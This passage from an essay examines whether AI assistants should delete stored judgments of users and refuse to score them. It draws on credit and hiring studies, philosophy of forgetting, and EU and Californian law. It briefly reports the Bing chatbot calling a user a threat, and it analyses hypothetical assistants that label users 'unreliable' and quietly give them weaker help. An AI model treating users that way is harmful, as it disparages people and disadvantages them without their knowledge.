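| Predicted risk after deletion | People | Change in new borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by at least 15% | About 608,000 | Up 11.8% |
| Rose by at least 15% | About 2.1 million | Down 6.4% |
| Both groups together | About 2.7 million | Down 3.5% |

Borrowing by defaulters rose 46% relative to non-defaulters, but part of that gap came from non-defaulters borrowing less, so a study that only compared the two groups would have overstated the law's success. The median interest rate on small loans also rose, from 26% to about 31%. The people who lost most were poorer people with small loans who had paid their bills but could no longer prove it after the deletion. In nearly every other way, they resembled the people who gained most.

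The deleted records contained useful information. Within three years, the number of people with reported defaults had almost returned to its old level, partly because many people whose records were deleted defaulted again. Liberman and colleagues estimate that the law made the credit market less efficient overall, but their estimate depends on how much lenders charge above their costs and leaves out benefits elsewhere, such as in the job market.

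Deletion doesn't always backfire like this. Madeira, in *The impact of information laws on consumer credit access*, compared the 2012 law with a narrower one from 2010, which deleted the missed payments of people who were briefly unemployed. The earlier law increased welfare and access to loans. This may be because a payment missed after losing a job is weaker evidence of how someone will behave once they have work again. If so, the best records to erase are those that make a bad period look like bad character, and an assistant's stored judgment of a user based on one angry evening seems to be one of them.

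### Removing the question from job applications

The strongest evidence against withholding information comes from hiring. "Ban the Box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on job applications, usually with a box to tick. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2018) reports an experiment in which the researchers sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect. They randomly varied whether each man had a felony conviction and whether his name was distinctively Black or white.

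*Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary from the poverty research center J-PAL, reports that employers that asked about criminal records called back 13.4% of applicants without a record and 8.2% of those with one. But when these employers had to remove the question, the racial gap in callbacks grew about sixfold.

| Employers that removed the box | Callbacks for Black applicants | Callbacks for white applicants |
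|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 10.7% | 11.5% |
| After the law | 10.4% | 14.8% |

White men with records gained the most. Black men without records lost, because employers could no longer see that they had none. This is statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by beliefs about their group when information about that person is missing.

The employers also guessed badly at who had a criminal record. Some applicants had a GED, a certificate for people who didn't finish high school, which in the real world predicts a criminal record much better than race does. Employers ignored it. They also ignored a one-year gap in employment, which weighs slightly against the theory that such gaps explain the lasting damage from a record. Agan and Starr conclude that employers were relying on exaggerated ideas about racial differences in conviction rates.

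The experiment counted callbacks for entry-level jobs, but other studies looked at employment, and their findings are divided. The Washington Examiner's *Study: "Ban the Box" Can Increase Racial Discrimination* reports that the economist Jennifer Doleac found lower employment among Black and Hispanic men without college degrees after ban-the-box laws. Shoag and Veuger found that the laws helped low-skilled Black workers and probably harmed women.

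A milder version of the same problem appeared with American credit reports. In 2017, the reports dropped tax liens and other public records except bankruptcies. After a year, people who lost a record had become 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, credit among people who had never had such a record shifted away from groups in which the records were common.

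### Would an assistant guess in the same way?

For assistants, the objection is that a model with no individual judgment of a user will rely on the user's age, sex, religion or way of writing instead. No study described here has tested this directly, but the worry is reasonable. Some of the unsupported claims in Sun and colleagues' tests rested on group stereotypes, and the models in Fang and colleagues' experiments answered the same question differently depending on the user's religion or age.

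In those experiments, though, the models got the group traits from a profile. An assistant that deletes its judgments but keeps demographic details is like an employer who can't see an applicant's record but can still read the name. So designers who refuse to score users should also keep irrelevant group traits out of the model's context. They can't remove every cue, because spelling, dialect and subject matter all reveal something about a person.

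Agan and Starr's method would be a good way to test this. Researchers could send an assistant identical requests from invented users of different backgrounds, giving it either no memory of the user, facts and preferences only, or facts and preferences plus a rating of the user's ability. If the gap in how it treated the groups narrowed only when it had the rating, refusing to score would leave the gap wider. If facts and preferences alone narrowed it just as much, the objection would count against forgetting everything but not against refusing to score.

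The second result seems more likely for ordinary help, because an assistant can ask the user, which these employers couldn't do with applicants. A retired engineer who gets a simplified answer can also ask for the full derivation in the next message, while a rejected applicant rarely gets to explain anything.

Credit and jobs are also limited in a way that explanations are not. Lenders in Chile charged reliable borrowers more because they expected more of their loans to fail, but an assistant can give one person a detailed answer without giving anyone else a worse one. A default is also a documented event that helps predict later defaults, whereas "manipulative" may be a model's reading of a joke, so deleting that label may lose very little information.

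The comparison is much closer when a provider must decide whom to trust with something dangerous. A company that can't tell a security researcher from a criminal may refuse both, and the researcher then loses out much as Chile's reliable borrowers did. The comparison also holds when a company passes its scores to lenders or employers, which the law restricts in some cases, because the user is then applying for a loan or a job.

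## Is there a moral duty to forget?

People probably owe it to one another to let some old stories go, and companies that store information about their users can have a similar duty. This duty mostly covers outdated or wrongly obtained information, other people's interests can outweigh it, and it doesn't always require deletion. It has little bearing on a judgment an assistant has just formed, so refusing to score users needs a separate defense.

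In *The Importance of Forgetting*, Basu argues that holding on to the wrong story about someone can wrong them even if it never keeps them from getting a loan or a job. Her argument therefore doesn't depend on the results of credit and hiring studies, which measure who gains and who loses when a record disappears.

### Basu's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can wrong someone by what they believe about them.
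2. Who someone is depends partly on how other people think of them.
3. People change, so some stories about them stop fitting.
4. Therefore, people sometimes owe it to one another to let old stories go.

Basu takes the first premise from earlier work, some of it with the philosopher Mark Schroeder, on doxastic wronging. This means wronging a person by what you believe about them. If your mother thinks you have wasted your degree, then on Basu's view she wrongs you just by believing it, even though it would hurt more if she announced it at a dinner party.

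The second premise comes from another philosopher, Hilde Lindemann, who thinks a person's identity consists of stories, some of which other people tell. Friends and relatives "hold" someone in an identity by keeping those stories going, and they "let go" by dropping the ones that no longer fit. Basu's example is her own coming out. Her parents would have wronged her if they had gone on thinking of her as the person they had expected her to be.

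A person can let go of a fact and still remember it. Bryan (2026) points out in *Political Forgetting* that someone who can recall a trans friend's former name does nothing wrong, as long as they treat it as irrelevant.

Institutions have forgotten for similar reasons. American juvenile courts used to destroy their records because they expected children to outgrow their mistakes. In 1965, Arizona's supreme court wrote of burying youthful errors in "the graveyard of the forgotten past." Lawmakers weakened these protections in the 1980s and 90s. A child's arrest record may now go to a school and to social services, which each keep it under their own rules.

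In some of Basu's other examples, the reason to forget is that the person had no right to the information, even though it may be up to date. A burglar reads the notes on your desk, or someone looking up a job candidate's publications comes across intimate photos that an ex has posted. Assistants mostly learn about users from the users themselves, so this reason applies more to information about third parties. A user who pastes in a sister's private messages, for example, has given the assistant something the sister never agreed to share.

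The duty to forget that Basu proposes has limits. In Elena Ferrante's novel *My Brilliant Friend*, Lila wants to vanish without a trace, and Basu thinks nobody can demand to be forgotten so completely. The duty is also prima facie, meaning that it can be defeated by stronger reasons, such as the public's interest in misconduct that a whistleblower has exposed.

The second premise is the weakest one for assistants. Many people's sense of who they are includes their mother's opinion of them, but surely not a note in a recipe assistant. An AI companion's impressions come closer to playing that role. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, quotes a participant who complained, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded." In another participant's role-play, two years of story time passed and a character's grades improved, but the companion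 went back to treating the character as a poor student. These users objected to companions failing to revise their impressions, not to companions forming them.

### Forgetting on demand

A duty to forget seems unfair because nobody can forget something just by deciding to. Basu replies that people already hold one another responsible for things they don't directly control. Her parents once forgot to pick her up from school, for example, and she could reasonably mind. People also have some indirect control over memory. They can stop dwelling on something, and in experiments, people told to forget a list of words often can. She worries more about technology. An embarrassing notice in a local newspaper used to fade from memory because finding it meant a trip to the library, but a search engine can bring it up for anyone who types the person's name.

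A company can delete a note from a database at will, which people can't do with their memories. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) argue in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* that this ability raises the moral standard. If people can only have duties they are able to fulfill, a friend can't have a duty to erase an embarrassing memory exactly, but a company might.

They are mainly concerned with trained models, where removing data is much harder than deleting a note. But they think companies sometimes choose not to remove data even when they could. Stability AI retrained its image generator after removing explicit pictures from the training data, but left in the work of artists who had objected.

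One objection to Basu is weaker for databases than for minds. People have a strong claim to freedom of thought, which fits awkwardly with a duty not to think certain things about others, but a company has no comparable claim over a database of its customers. Still, being able to delete something is not a reason to delete it, since a company can also delete a user's list of allergies.

### Expiry dates

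In his 2009 book *Delete*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger proposed that people who save digital information should also choose an expiry date, after which software would delete it. He wrote that for most of history, "forgetting has remained just a bit easier and cheaper than remembering" (quoted in Dorri and Zwick, 2025, *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*). Digital storage reversed this. An expiry date would make forgetting the default again, and choosing one would make people consider how long they need the information.

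One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* wanted something similar for a passing mood: "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough."

An expiry date is a crude substitute for noticing that someone has changed. Moods pass in an evening, allergies can last a lifetime, and a person's politics might change next month or never. The proposal also assumes people know what they are saving. Users can't choose an expiry date for "poor self-control" if they don't know the assistant has inferred it, so the company would have to set one for them.

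Dorri and Zwick also argue for expiry because complete logs give a company power over its users. In most human relationships both sides forget, so neither can use the past very effectively against the other. In one of their examples, a customer disputes a denied loan and the company quotes archived conversations that the customer has no copy of. Deleting the logs would remove this advantage, but so would giving the customer a full copy, so the argument only partly supports forgetting. Dorri and Zwick themselves recommend both forgetting and equal access to records.

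### Throwing away evidence

A duty to forget can look like a duty to be irrational. Marušić and White, who think beliefs can wrong people, set out the underlying puzzle in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (2018). Moral considerations don't affect whether a belief is true, so they seem to be the wrong kind of reason for giving it up. And if the evidence already counts against the belief, moral ones seem to add nothing.

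In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre develop this into an attack on Basu's first premise. In an example they take from Basu and Schroeder, you have been getting over a drinking problem, a colleague spills wine on your sleeve, and your partner smells it and concludes that you're drinking again. Basu and Schroeder can say that such a serious belief needs better evidence than a smell.

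But suppose your partner doesn't fully believe you're drinking and only becomes 80% confident, up from 10%. You would probably still be hurt, and for the same reason, yet 80% could be exactly what the evidence supports. If your partner wrongs you even then, they are morally required to ignore the evidence. It's hard to see how anyone could do that knowingly, since "the evidence shows you're drinking, but I refuse to believe it" is close to a contradiction. Enoch and Spectre conclude that beliefs in themselves never wrong anyone, though related acts can, such as blaming you or not asking for an explanation first.

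This is a strong objection to doxastic wronging, and it applies directly to scores, which are often probabilities. It is much weaker against a duty to delete records, because deletion is an act that a company can perform without believing anything that goes against the evidence.

Deletion might still make an assistant less accurate. Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2019) argue in *Don't forget forgetting* that forgetting can be rational for anyone with a limited memory. They simulated groups whose members discuss a question but can remember only so many facts, and found that how members choose what to forget can affect the group's conclusions as much as how they share information. However, this defense depends on memory being scarce, and storing text is cheap. An assistant's context is scarce, but that is a reason to retrieve fewer notes, not to store fewer.

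Basu has a better reply in a footnote, where she observes that old evidence about a person predicts less well. Suppose a user's chats make it 80% likely that they are impatient, compared with 30% for people in general. Suppose also that each year there is a 20% chance that the user changes so much that the old chats become uninformative. After *t* years, the chats support a probability of

0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ

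In this invented example, the estimated chance that the user is impatient is 46% after five years and 35% after ten. Deleting the evidence after ten years loses little accuracy, because the estimate only falls from 35% to 30%. Keeping an undated note that reads "User is impatient" is a much bigger mistake if the assistant still treats that as 80% likely. The most accurate policy would be to keep the evidence with its date and discount it properly, so accuracy alone doesn't require deletion. But an assistant that can't discount old notes reliably would often do better without them.

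### Other people's claims

Some things ought to be remembered, and victims often have the best claim to decide which. In 1660, after the English Civil War, the Earl of Clarendon urged the country's leaders to practice the "excellent art of forgetfulness." He served the king who had just regained the throne, so his own side had a lot to gain from forgetting. Basu accepts that people should never forget some atrocious crimes, and that a duty to know about past injustice can override the duty to forget. *…And if there was also a duty to forget*, an essay in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues that remembrance isn't an absolute duty either, because forgetting is sometimes the only safe choice.

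Bryan thinks a political community can be justified in giving less attention to part of its past, but only under three conditions. Doing so must not hide something that still puts a group at a serious and unjust disadvantage, all the groups concerned must endorse it, and people must remain free to raise the subject again when there is good reason to.

Bryan is writing about nations, but the conditions also work reasonably well for an assistant's notes. Forgetting most notes would easily meet them, since nobody else loses anything if an assistant forgets that a user was impatient in March. Forgetting "I shouted at my son again" might not, because if the boy is in danger, he has a stake in the record and nobody has asked him. The third condition favors archival forgetting, which leaves a retrievable copy, over permanent deletion. Someone who has told an assistant about a partner's violence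 may want to forget it for a year and then need all the dates.

Basu also links forgetting to forgiveness. Someone who says they have forgiven you but keeps bringing up what you did hasn't fully forgiven you. A man with an exceptionally detailed memory of his own life reports that he finds forgiving harder because he can't forget. But forgiving someone requires remembering what they did, at least at first, so a person who has merely forgotten an insult hasn't forgiven it. The philosopher Monique Wonderly also argues that people can be justified in taking forgiveness back, which they couldn't do if they had forgotten the wrong. Basu can reply that the forgiving comes first and the memory fades afterward.

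This helps with friends and families but not much with assistants. Only the son can forgive the parent for shouting, because he was the one shouted at. The parent can reasonably ask an assistant for tact. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "civil inattention" for the courtesy of not paying undue attention to strangers in public. Basu extends the idea to forgetting what someone would rather you hadn't seen.

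### Would silos be enough?

Contextual integrity suggests a less drastic rule than deletion. The assistant keeps the parent's remark but uses it only for questions about parenting. The norms Nissenbaum describes can be quite specific. For example, patients tell doctors about their bodies but doctors don't tell patients about theirs, and customers share their finances with a bank but not their love lives.

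Basu comes close to accepting this. She grants that if people could remember something without it affecting them at all, they might have no duty to forget it, since information with no effect is as good as forgotten. People can't isolate a memory that completely, but software can leave a note out of the model's context, so siloing should work better for assistants than for people.

But it doesn't account for change. If the son is now fifteen, an assistant that still brings up the shouting in conversations about parenting is using the remark in the right context but treating an old account of the parent as current. Nissenbaum's norms could include time limits, but then memories in the silo would also have to expire.

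Some people will also object to a company having the information at all. Aslam and colleagues compare this to a state that records its citizens' movements and promises never to use the records. Even if everyone believed the promise, many would think the state had no business knowing. This objection is persuasive for information about movements or health, but much less so for a preference for short answers, which few people would mind a company keeping. Silos also aren't yet reliable, as the leaks in CIMemories showed.

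### Can software wrong anyone?

An assistant may have no beliefs, in which case it can't wrong anyone by believing something. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) counts a system as having a belief, or at least a "belief-like" state, if it tends to reason and act as if something were true. By that standard, an assistant that gives a user simpler explanations because of a saved note has something like the belief that the user struggles with complex ideas.

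Ma and Valton's main example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether people charged with crimes will reoffend. It gave a risk score of 8 to a Black woman whose earlier offenses were four juvenile misdemeanors, and a 3 to a white man who had committed two armed robberies. They agree that a judge who lengthened her sentence because of the score would wrong her. They disagree about whether the score would wrong her if nobody saw it or acted on it.

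Whether Enoch and Spectre are right matters little for assistants. A company decides what its software infers about people, how long to store the results and what to use them for. Those decisions are acts, and people can be responsible for them whether or not the software believes anything. If Enoch and Spectre are right, users lose only the complaint about stored judgments that never affect anyone, and companies have little reason to store such judgments.

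### What refusing to score adds

A duty to forget old information doesn't apply to new information. If an assistant labels the parent "high risk" five minutes after the remark about shouting, the label isn't outdated and the parent supplied the evidence willingly, so any objection has to be to the judgment itself.

Crawford argues in *Wronging in Believing* that a belief can wrong someone when it comes from an inference whose underlying principle other people could strongly object to. A parent who admits to shouting has a good objection to a rule that turns that one admission into the label "poor self-control." The rule penalizes candor, because parents who shout but don't mention it get no label.

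A second objection concerns equality. The philosopher Ian Carter argues that people differ in the abilities that make them moral agents, and that treating them as equals means not examining those differences, provided each person has enough of the abilities. He calls this opacity respect. Critics reply that people assess one another's abilities all the time and could hardly live together otherwise. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) considers two ways to limit the idea. The duty could apply only to how the state treats citizens. Or individuals could owe opacity respect to one another for the most basic abilities, while the state owes it for some others too.

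The narrower version exempts assistants unless a government uses them. Under the broader one, a rating of someone's self-control looks suspect, because self-control is close to the core of the ability to run one's own life, but a score of 0.48 on word problems does not, so Alice's mathematics program could keep it. This distinction seems about right. It also leaves an assistant free to adapt an answer to the user, as a tutor would, without storing a judgment about them.

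The arguments therefore support different rules:

| Argument | For forgetting | For refusing to score |
|---|---|---|
| People change | Yes, when a story no longer fits | Yes for old scores, no for new ones |
| The information was wrongly obtained | Yes, immediately | Only for scores based on it |
| The company remembers more than the user | Partly, since giving the user a copy also helps | Partly, since showing the user the score also helps |
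| The user could object to the inference | Only the inference, since the remark can stay | Yes |
| Equals shouldn't measure one another's basic abilities | No | Yes, for those abilities |

A friend who remembers everything you have ever told them, but has never ranked you against anyone, could embarrass you badly and may be slow to notice that you have changed. But they also know why you missed appointments, and you can argue with them about it. A stranger who knows only that you scored 3 out of 10 for reliability has no secrets of yours to reveal, but can compare you with a thousand other people in a second, and you can't challenge the score because the evidence behind it is gone.

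The friend is clearly better for advice. Someone who mainly fears exposure might prefer the stranger, at least until the score is used to decide something important. The comparison also suggests that a company should delete the scores before the conversations they are based on, or at the latest together with them, because an assistant that keeps only the scores is like the stranger.

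## What does the law say about erasure and scoring?

People in the European Union can make a company erase much of what an assistant has stored about them, including its inferences about things they never stated, but in practice they usually have to ask. EU law also bans AI scoring of people when the score leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment, but a company can rate its users' characters if the ratings don't lead to such treatment. Californians have a narrower right to deletion, which may not cover inferences.

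### Google Spain

In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices about an auction of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who had social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to the notices, although he had settled the matter years before. He complained to Spain's data protection agency. The agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper, because a ministry had ordered it to print the notices, but upheld his complaint against Google.

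Google challenged the decision, and in 2014 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Google Spain* that people can have links removed from search results for their own name. The information must be inadequate, irrelevant, out of date or excessive, but it can be true, and the person doesn't have to show that it has harmed them. The public's interest can outweigh the request, for example if the person has a role in public life.

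The ruling left the notices on the newspaper's website, and a search that didn't use his name could still find them. In Basu's terms, this is archival forgetting. The court's reasoning also resembles Basu's, since it accepted that a company can lawfully process accurate information about someone at first and later lose that right simply because time has passed.

A saved memory is a different kind of record, because the company's own software wrote it and there is no public original to protect. *Google Spain* is more relevant to assistants that search the web. When the Bing chatbot looked up Marvin von Hagen and called him a threat, it used his name much as a search engine would. Someone in his position could ask the provider to leave an old page out of answers about them, though a court might not treat a chatbot's answer like a list of links.

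### When a company has to erase

Article 17 of the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, gives people a broader right to erasure. In its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, lists six grounds for using this right. The examples in this table are invented.

| Ground | Example with an assistant |
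|---|---|
| The company no longer needs the data for its purpose | Hotel bookings for a trip that is over |
| The user withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis | A user who opted in to memory turns it off |
| The user successfully objects, or objects to direct marketing | A user doesn't want ads based on saved memories |
| The company processed the data unlawfully | The assistant stored a diagnosis without the consent it needed |
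| Another law requires erasure | A legal time limit for keeping the data has passed |
| An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent | An adult wants to delete what they told a chatbot at 13 |

A company can refuse to erase data it needs for one of five reasons: freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving or research, or legal claims. Giving better answers isn't one of them. The company normally has a month to respond and can take two more if it tells the person about the delay.

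When a German court released someone from their remaining debts, the public insolvency register kept the record for six months, but SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, kept its own copy for three years. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a private agency can't keep this information longer than the public register does. It gave weight to the purpose of releasing people from debt, which is to let them take part in economic life again. No public register sets a comparable limit for an assistant's note such as "User is impatient," so a court would have much less basis for setting one.

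### A saved note, an inference and a sister

Suppose the parent from the earlier examples asks the company to delete "User shouted at their son." This is the easy case, although the parent's grounds for deletion depend on the company's legal basis for storing the note. If the company relied on consent, the parent can withdraw it. If it relied on its contract with the parent, it no longer needs the note once the parent turns memory off. If it relied on its "legitimate interests," the parent can object, and the company would then need compelling grounds to continue. It's hard to imagine a compelling reason to personalize someone's answers against their will. The company might still keep a separate copy for a legal claim, and a court order to preserve chats can delay deletion.

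"User has poor self-control" is a harder case because the parent never provided it, but Article 17 very probably covers it. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments, and that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's failed exam were the candidate's personal data. A company might argue that the note is its own analysis rather than the parent's data, and cite a 2014 case in which the same court held that an official's legal analysis of a residence permit application wasn't itself the applicant's personal data. But a stored judgment of a user looks much more like an examiner's comment than a legal analysis.

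The GDPR also lets people correct inaccurate data, but this works better for a wrong birthday than for a character judgment. The parent would have to show that they have good self-control, and it's unclear what would prove that. With erasure, the parent usually doesn't need to prove the judgment false. They would also need to ask for the system's conclusions to be erased, because a request to delete one chat may leave those behind, as happens with the topics in Claude's current memory.

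If a user tells an assistant about a sister's miscarriage, the assistant may save it. The GDPR doesn't apply to what people do in their purely private lives, so the user didn't violate it by mentioning the miscarriage, but it does apply to the company that supplies the assistant. The sister therefore has her own right to erasure, and a strong case for using it, because the GDPR gives health data special protection and she never agreed to its storage.

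In practice she will rarely use it. She probably doesn't know about the note, and if she appears in it only as "user's sister", the company may be unable to find it. Even confirming that the note exists would reveal to her what her sibling has been discussing with a chatbot. The user may also have a good reason to keep the note, such as wanting advice on how to support her. The law gives no simple rule for weighing her interests against the user's.

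The son has the same right as the sister, but a parent usually exercises a young child's rights on the child's behalf, and in this case the note embarrasses the parent.

### How well companies handle requests

During 2025, 32 data protection authorities checked how organizations apply Article 17. They contacted 7,943 organizations, and 764 answered their questionnaire. Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. Actual compliance may be somewhat worse, because the EDPB lists fear of an investigation among the possible reasons for not replying. More than half of the answers came from public bodies, so the results are only a rough guide to AI companies.

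Several of the failures could easily occur with an assistant's memory. Some organizations confused closing an account with erasing data. They let people delete a profile or an app, but kept the account and perhaps other data in their internal systems and believed they had complied. The same failure would occur if an assistant removed a chat from the user's screen but kept using a hidden profile.

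Other organizations couldn't find all the data that a request covered. One assumed that personal data in emails was always out of scope. A company that stores a remark in a chat log, a saved memory, a synthesized profile and a search index has more places where it could miss a copy.

Half of the authorities had concerns about backups. Many organizations had no procedure for applying erasure requests to backups and waited for a new backup to overwrite the old one. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup isn't always wise, but it wants organizations, as far as possible, to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if they restore a system. Otherwise, restoring a backup after a server failure could bring back a judgment about a user that an assistant had deleted.

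Some organizations also anonymized data poorly instead of deleting it, masking part of a record or replacing a name with a code. This would be a poor substitute for deleting a memory profile. A profile of a programmer in Half Moon Bay who is interested in databases and pelicans still identifies Simon Willison, even without his name.

More than a dozen authorities reported trouble with the exceptions. Some organizations applied them without looking at the individual case. An AI company could do the same with the exception for legal claims, which might conceivably justify keeping almost any chat.

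Most of the organizations hadn't received a single erasure request in the previous two years. Customers were less hesitant to make requests than employees or job applicants, so assistants probably get more of them than the average organization. Still, most records will remain if each person has to request erasure, as with expungement in Michigan.

### California's narrower right

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, Californians can ask a business to delete personal information it has collected from them without needing any of Article 17's grounds, though small businesses are mostly exempt. For a saved memory of something the user typed, this is simpler than European law.

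The act counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone's psychology, intelligence or abilities. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers have a right to know about such inferences, even ones the business generated itself. But the right to delete covers only information "collected from" the consumer, and a business can argue that it didn't collect its inferences from them. A Californian may therefore be able to read "User has poor self-control" but not have it deleted. The sister would have the same difficulty with the note about her miscarriage, because the company collected it from someone else.

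Businesses can also keep information for internal uses that the consumer would reasonably expect given their relationship. This exception, which has no equivalent in Article 17, could be very broad for an assistant whose main advertised feature is remembering things.

A separate law, the Delete Act, lets Californians use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their data, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. The law covers companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, so it mostly doesn't apply to an assistant's provider. It could matter if a broker obtained an assistant's notes about someone.

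### Changes under negotiation

The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament should agree on its position in February 2027, and only then can the two sides negotiate a final text. Until they do, the existing rules apply.

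The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data someone could use to identify a person wouldn't always count as personal. This could have weakened the right to erasure, since a company might have argued that the law didn't cover a profile with the name removed. The member states rejected the change, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). But they want to simplify how organizations handle "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). This could make some requests easier to refuse, depending on the final wording.

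The most controversial amendment would make it easier for companies to use personal data for AI on the basis of their legitimate interests. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that this would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI." Rudl describes the change more narrowly, as a permission to train AI, and notes that people could still object. If noyb is right, users would find it harder to get a memory erased on the ground that the company stored it unlawfully. The right to object would then matter much more, but people can only object to processing they know about.

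### What the ban on social scoring covers

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act has banned "social scoring" since February 2025. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets each condition of the ban, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. No regulator had announced a case under the ban when the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, analyzed it in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

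The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people. The Commission interprets a score as a number, a ranking or a label, so "unreliable" counts as a score, as does 3 out of 10.

The evaluation must also take place "over a certain period of time." The Commission thinks this excludes a one-time rating based on one very specific context. If an assistant labels the parent "high risk" five minutes after a single remark, the label is probably outside the ban, even though a judgment based on so little evidence is among the hardest to defend morally. A memory synthesized from months of chats would easily meet the condition. The Commission also warns against reading the condition in a way that lets companies get around the ban.

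The score must also rest on social behavior or personal characteristics. Both terms are so broad that nearly every lasting judgment of a user would qualify. The European Commission counts paying debts, volunteering and behavior when using a service as social behavior, and health, interests and reliability as personal characteristics. The characteristics can be known, inferred or predicted.

The ban on scoring applies only if a score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment. The score doesn't have to be the only cause, but it must play an important enough part. Treatment can be "unfavourable" without harming anyone if it is worse than what others get. Rewards for people with good scores can count too, because everyone else is then treated worse by comparison.

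Finally, the treatment has to be unfair in at least one of two ways. It can occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, as when a life insurer sets prices using bank records of people's spending. This first test is close to Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. Or the treatment can be unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior. The Commission's examples include a city that withdraws benefits from residents partly because of late library books, and an agency that takes children from their families after minor lapses such as missed doctor's appointments. The second example should worry anyone who has told an assistant about shouting at a child, if such an agency could get hold of the chats.

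Much ordinary scoring remains legal. Lenders can assess borrowers on relevant financial data, and a shopping site can give faster refunds to customers who rarely return things. Platforms can profile their users for safety if the data is relevant and the penalties are proportionate.

### Automated decisions and the right to an explanation

Scores that the AI Act allows may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

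Companies that only produce scores used to have an obvious defense, that someone else made the decision. In another case, which the Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender had turned down a loan applicant after getting a score from SCHUFA. The applicant wanted to know more about how SCHUFA had reached the score. SCHUFA refused to reveal the weightings, which it considered a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

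The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would have had no way to get the score explained, since the lender that made the decision couldn't explain it and SCHUFA, which could, hadn't officially decided anything. If an AI company supplied landlords with reliability ratings based on its users' chats, and the landlords mostly followed them, the company couldn't escape Article 22 by saying that it never rejected a tenant itself.

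In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found the customer's credit too poor. The Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the scoring company had actually used their data to reach that result. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it has to show that part to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

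An AI company could give this kind of explanation by removing one note at a time from the assistant's context and generating the rating again. If "unreliable" disappears when three chats about missed anniversaries are left out, that suggests those chats contributed to the rating. But a language model can give different answers to the same input, so the company would need to repeat the test many times. Asking the model to explain the rating would take less computation, but its explanation might not match what produced the rating.

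The Commission's Digital Omnibus would also rewrite Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' first draft apparently dropped this change, but it could come back in the negotiations with Parliament.

### Two cases

In the first case, a user talks to an assistant about a relationship for several months, and the assistant's memory comes to include the label "unreliable." The user then asks for help with a job application and gets a shorter, more cautious cover letter than other people would. In the second case, a user repeatedly gets an assistant to write threatening messages, and the company restricts the account after several warnings.

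| Condition of the ban | "Unreliable" and the job application | Threats and the restricted account |
|---|---|---|
| A score | Yes, a stored label | Yes, if the system marks the account or counts violations |
| Over a period of time | Yes, several months | Yes, repeated violations |
| Behavior or characteristics | Yes, reliability | Yes, use of the service |
| Worse treatment because of the score | Probably, but hard to prove | Yes |
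| Unrelated context | Yes | No |
| Unjustified or disproportionate | Probably | Not if the penalty fits the abuse |
| Likely result | Banned, with serious doubts | Allowed |

The company in the first case would probably first argue that its assistant isn't a scoring system, because the European Commission applies the ban to systems intended or used for evaluating people, and this one exists to answer questions. That argument would fail for a design like PersonaVLM, which rates its users' personalities on purpose. It is much stronger if the memory software happened to write "unreliable" while summarizing chats. It is stronger still if the software stored only the chats and the model reached that conclusion while writing the letter, because then there may be no score at all, even though the user gets the same weak letter.

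Lawyers could also disagree about whether a weaker cover letter is serious enough. The Commission's examples involve lost benefits, higher insurance premiums and children taken from their parents. But its definition of unfavorable treatment doesn't require harm, and a weak letter can keep someone from getting a job.

The company might also argue that both conversations belong to one context, helping this user. I doubt a court would accept this. If everything a person tells a general-purpose assistant counted as one context, the condition would offer almost no protection against the companies that know the most about people. The answer would be different if the assistant had declined to write "never misses a deadline" because the user had described missing several at work. That information would come from a related context, and leaving out a false claim is hardly unfair treatment.

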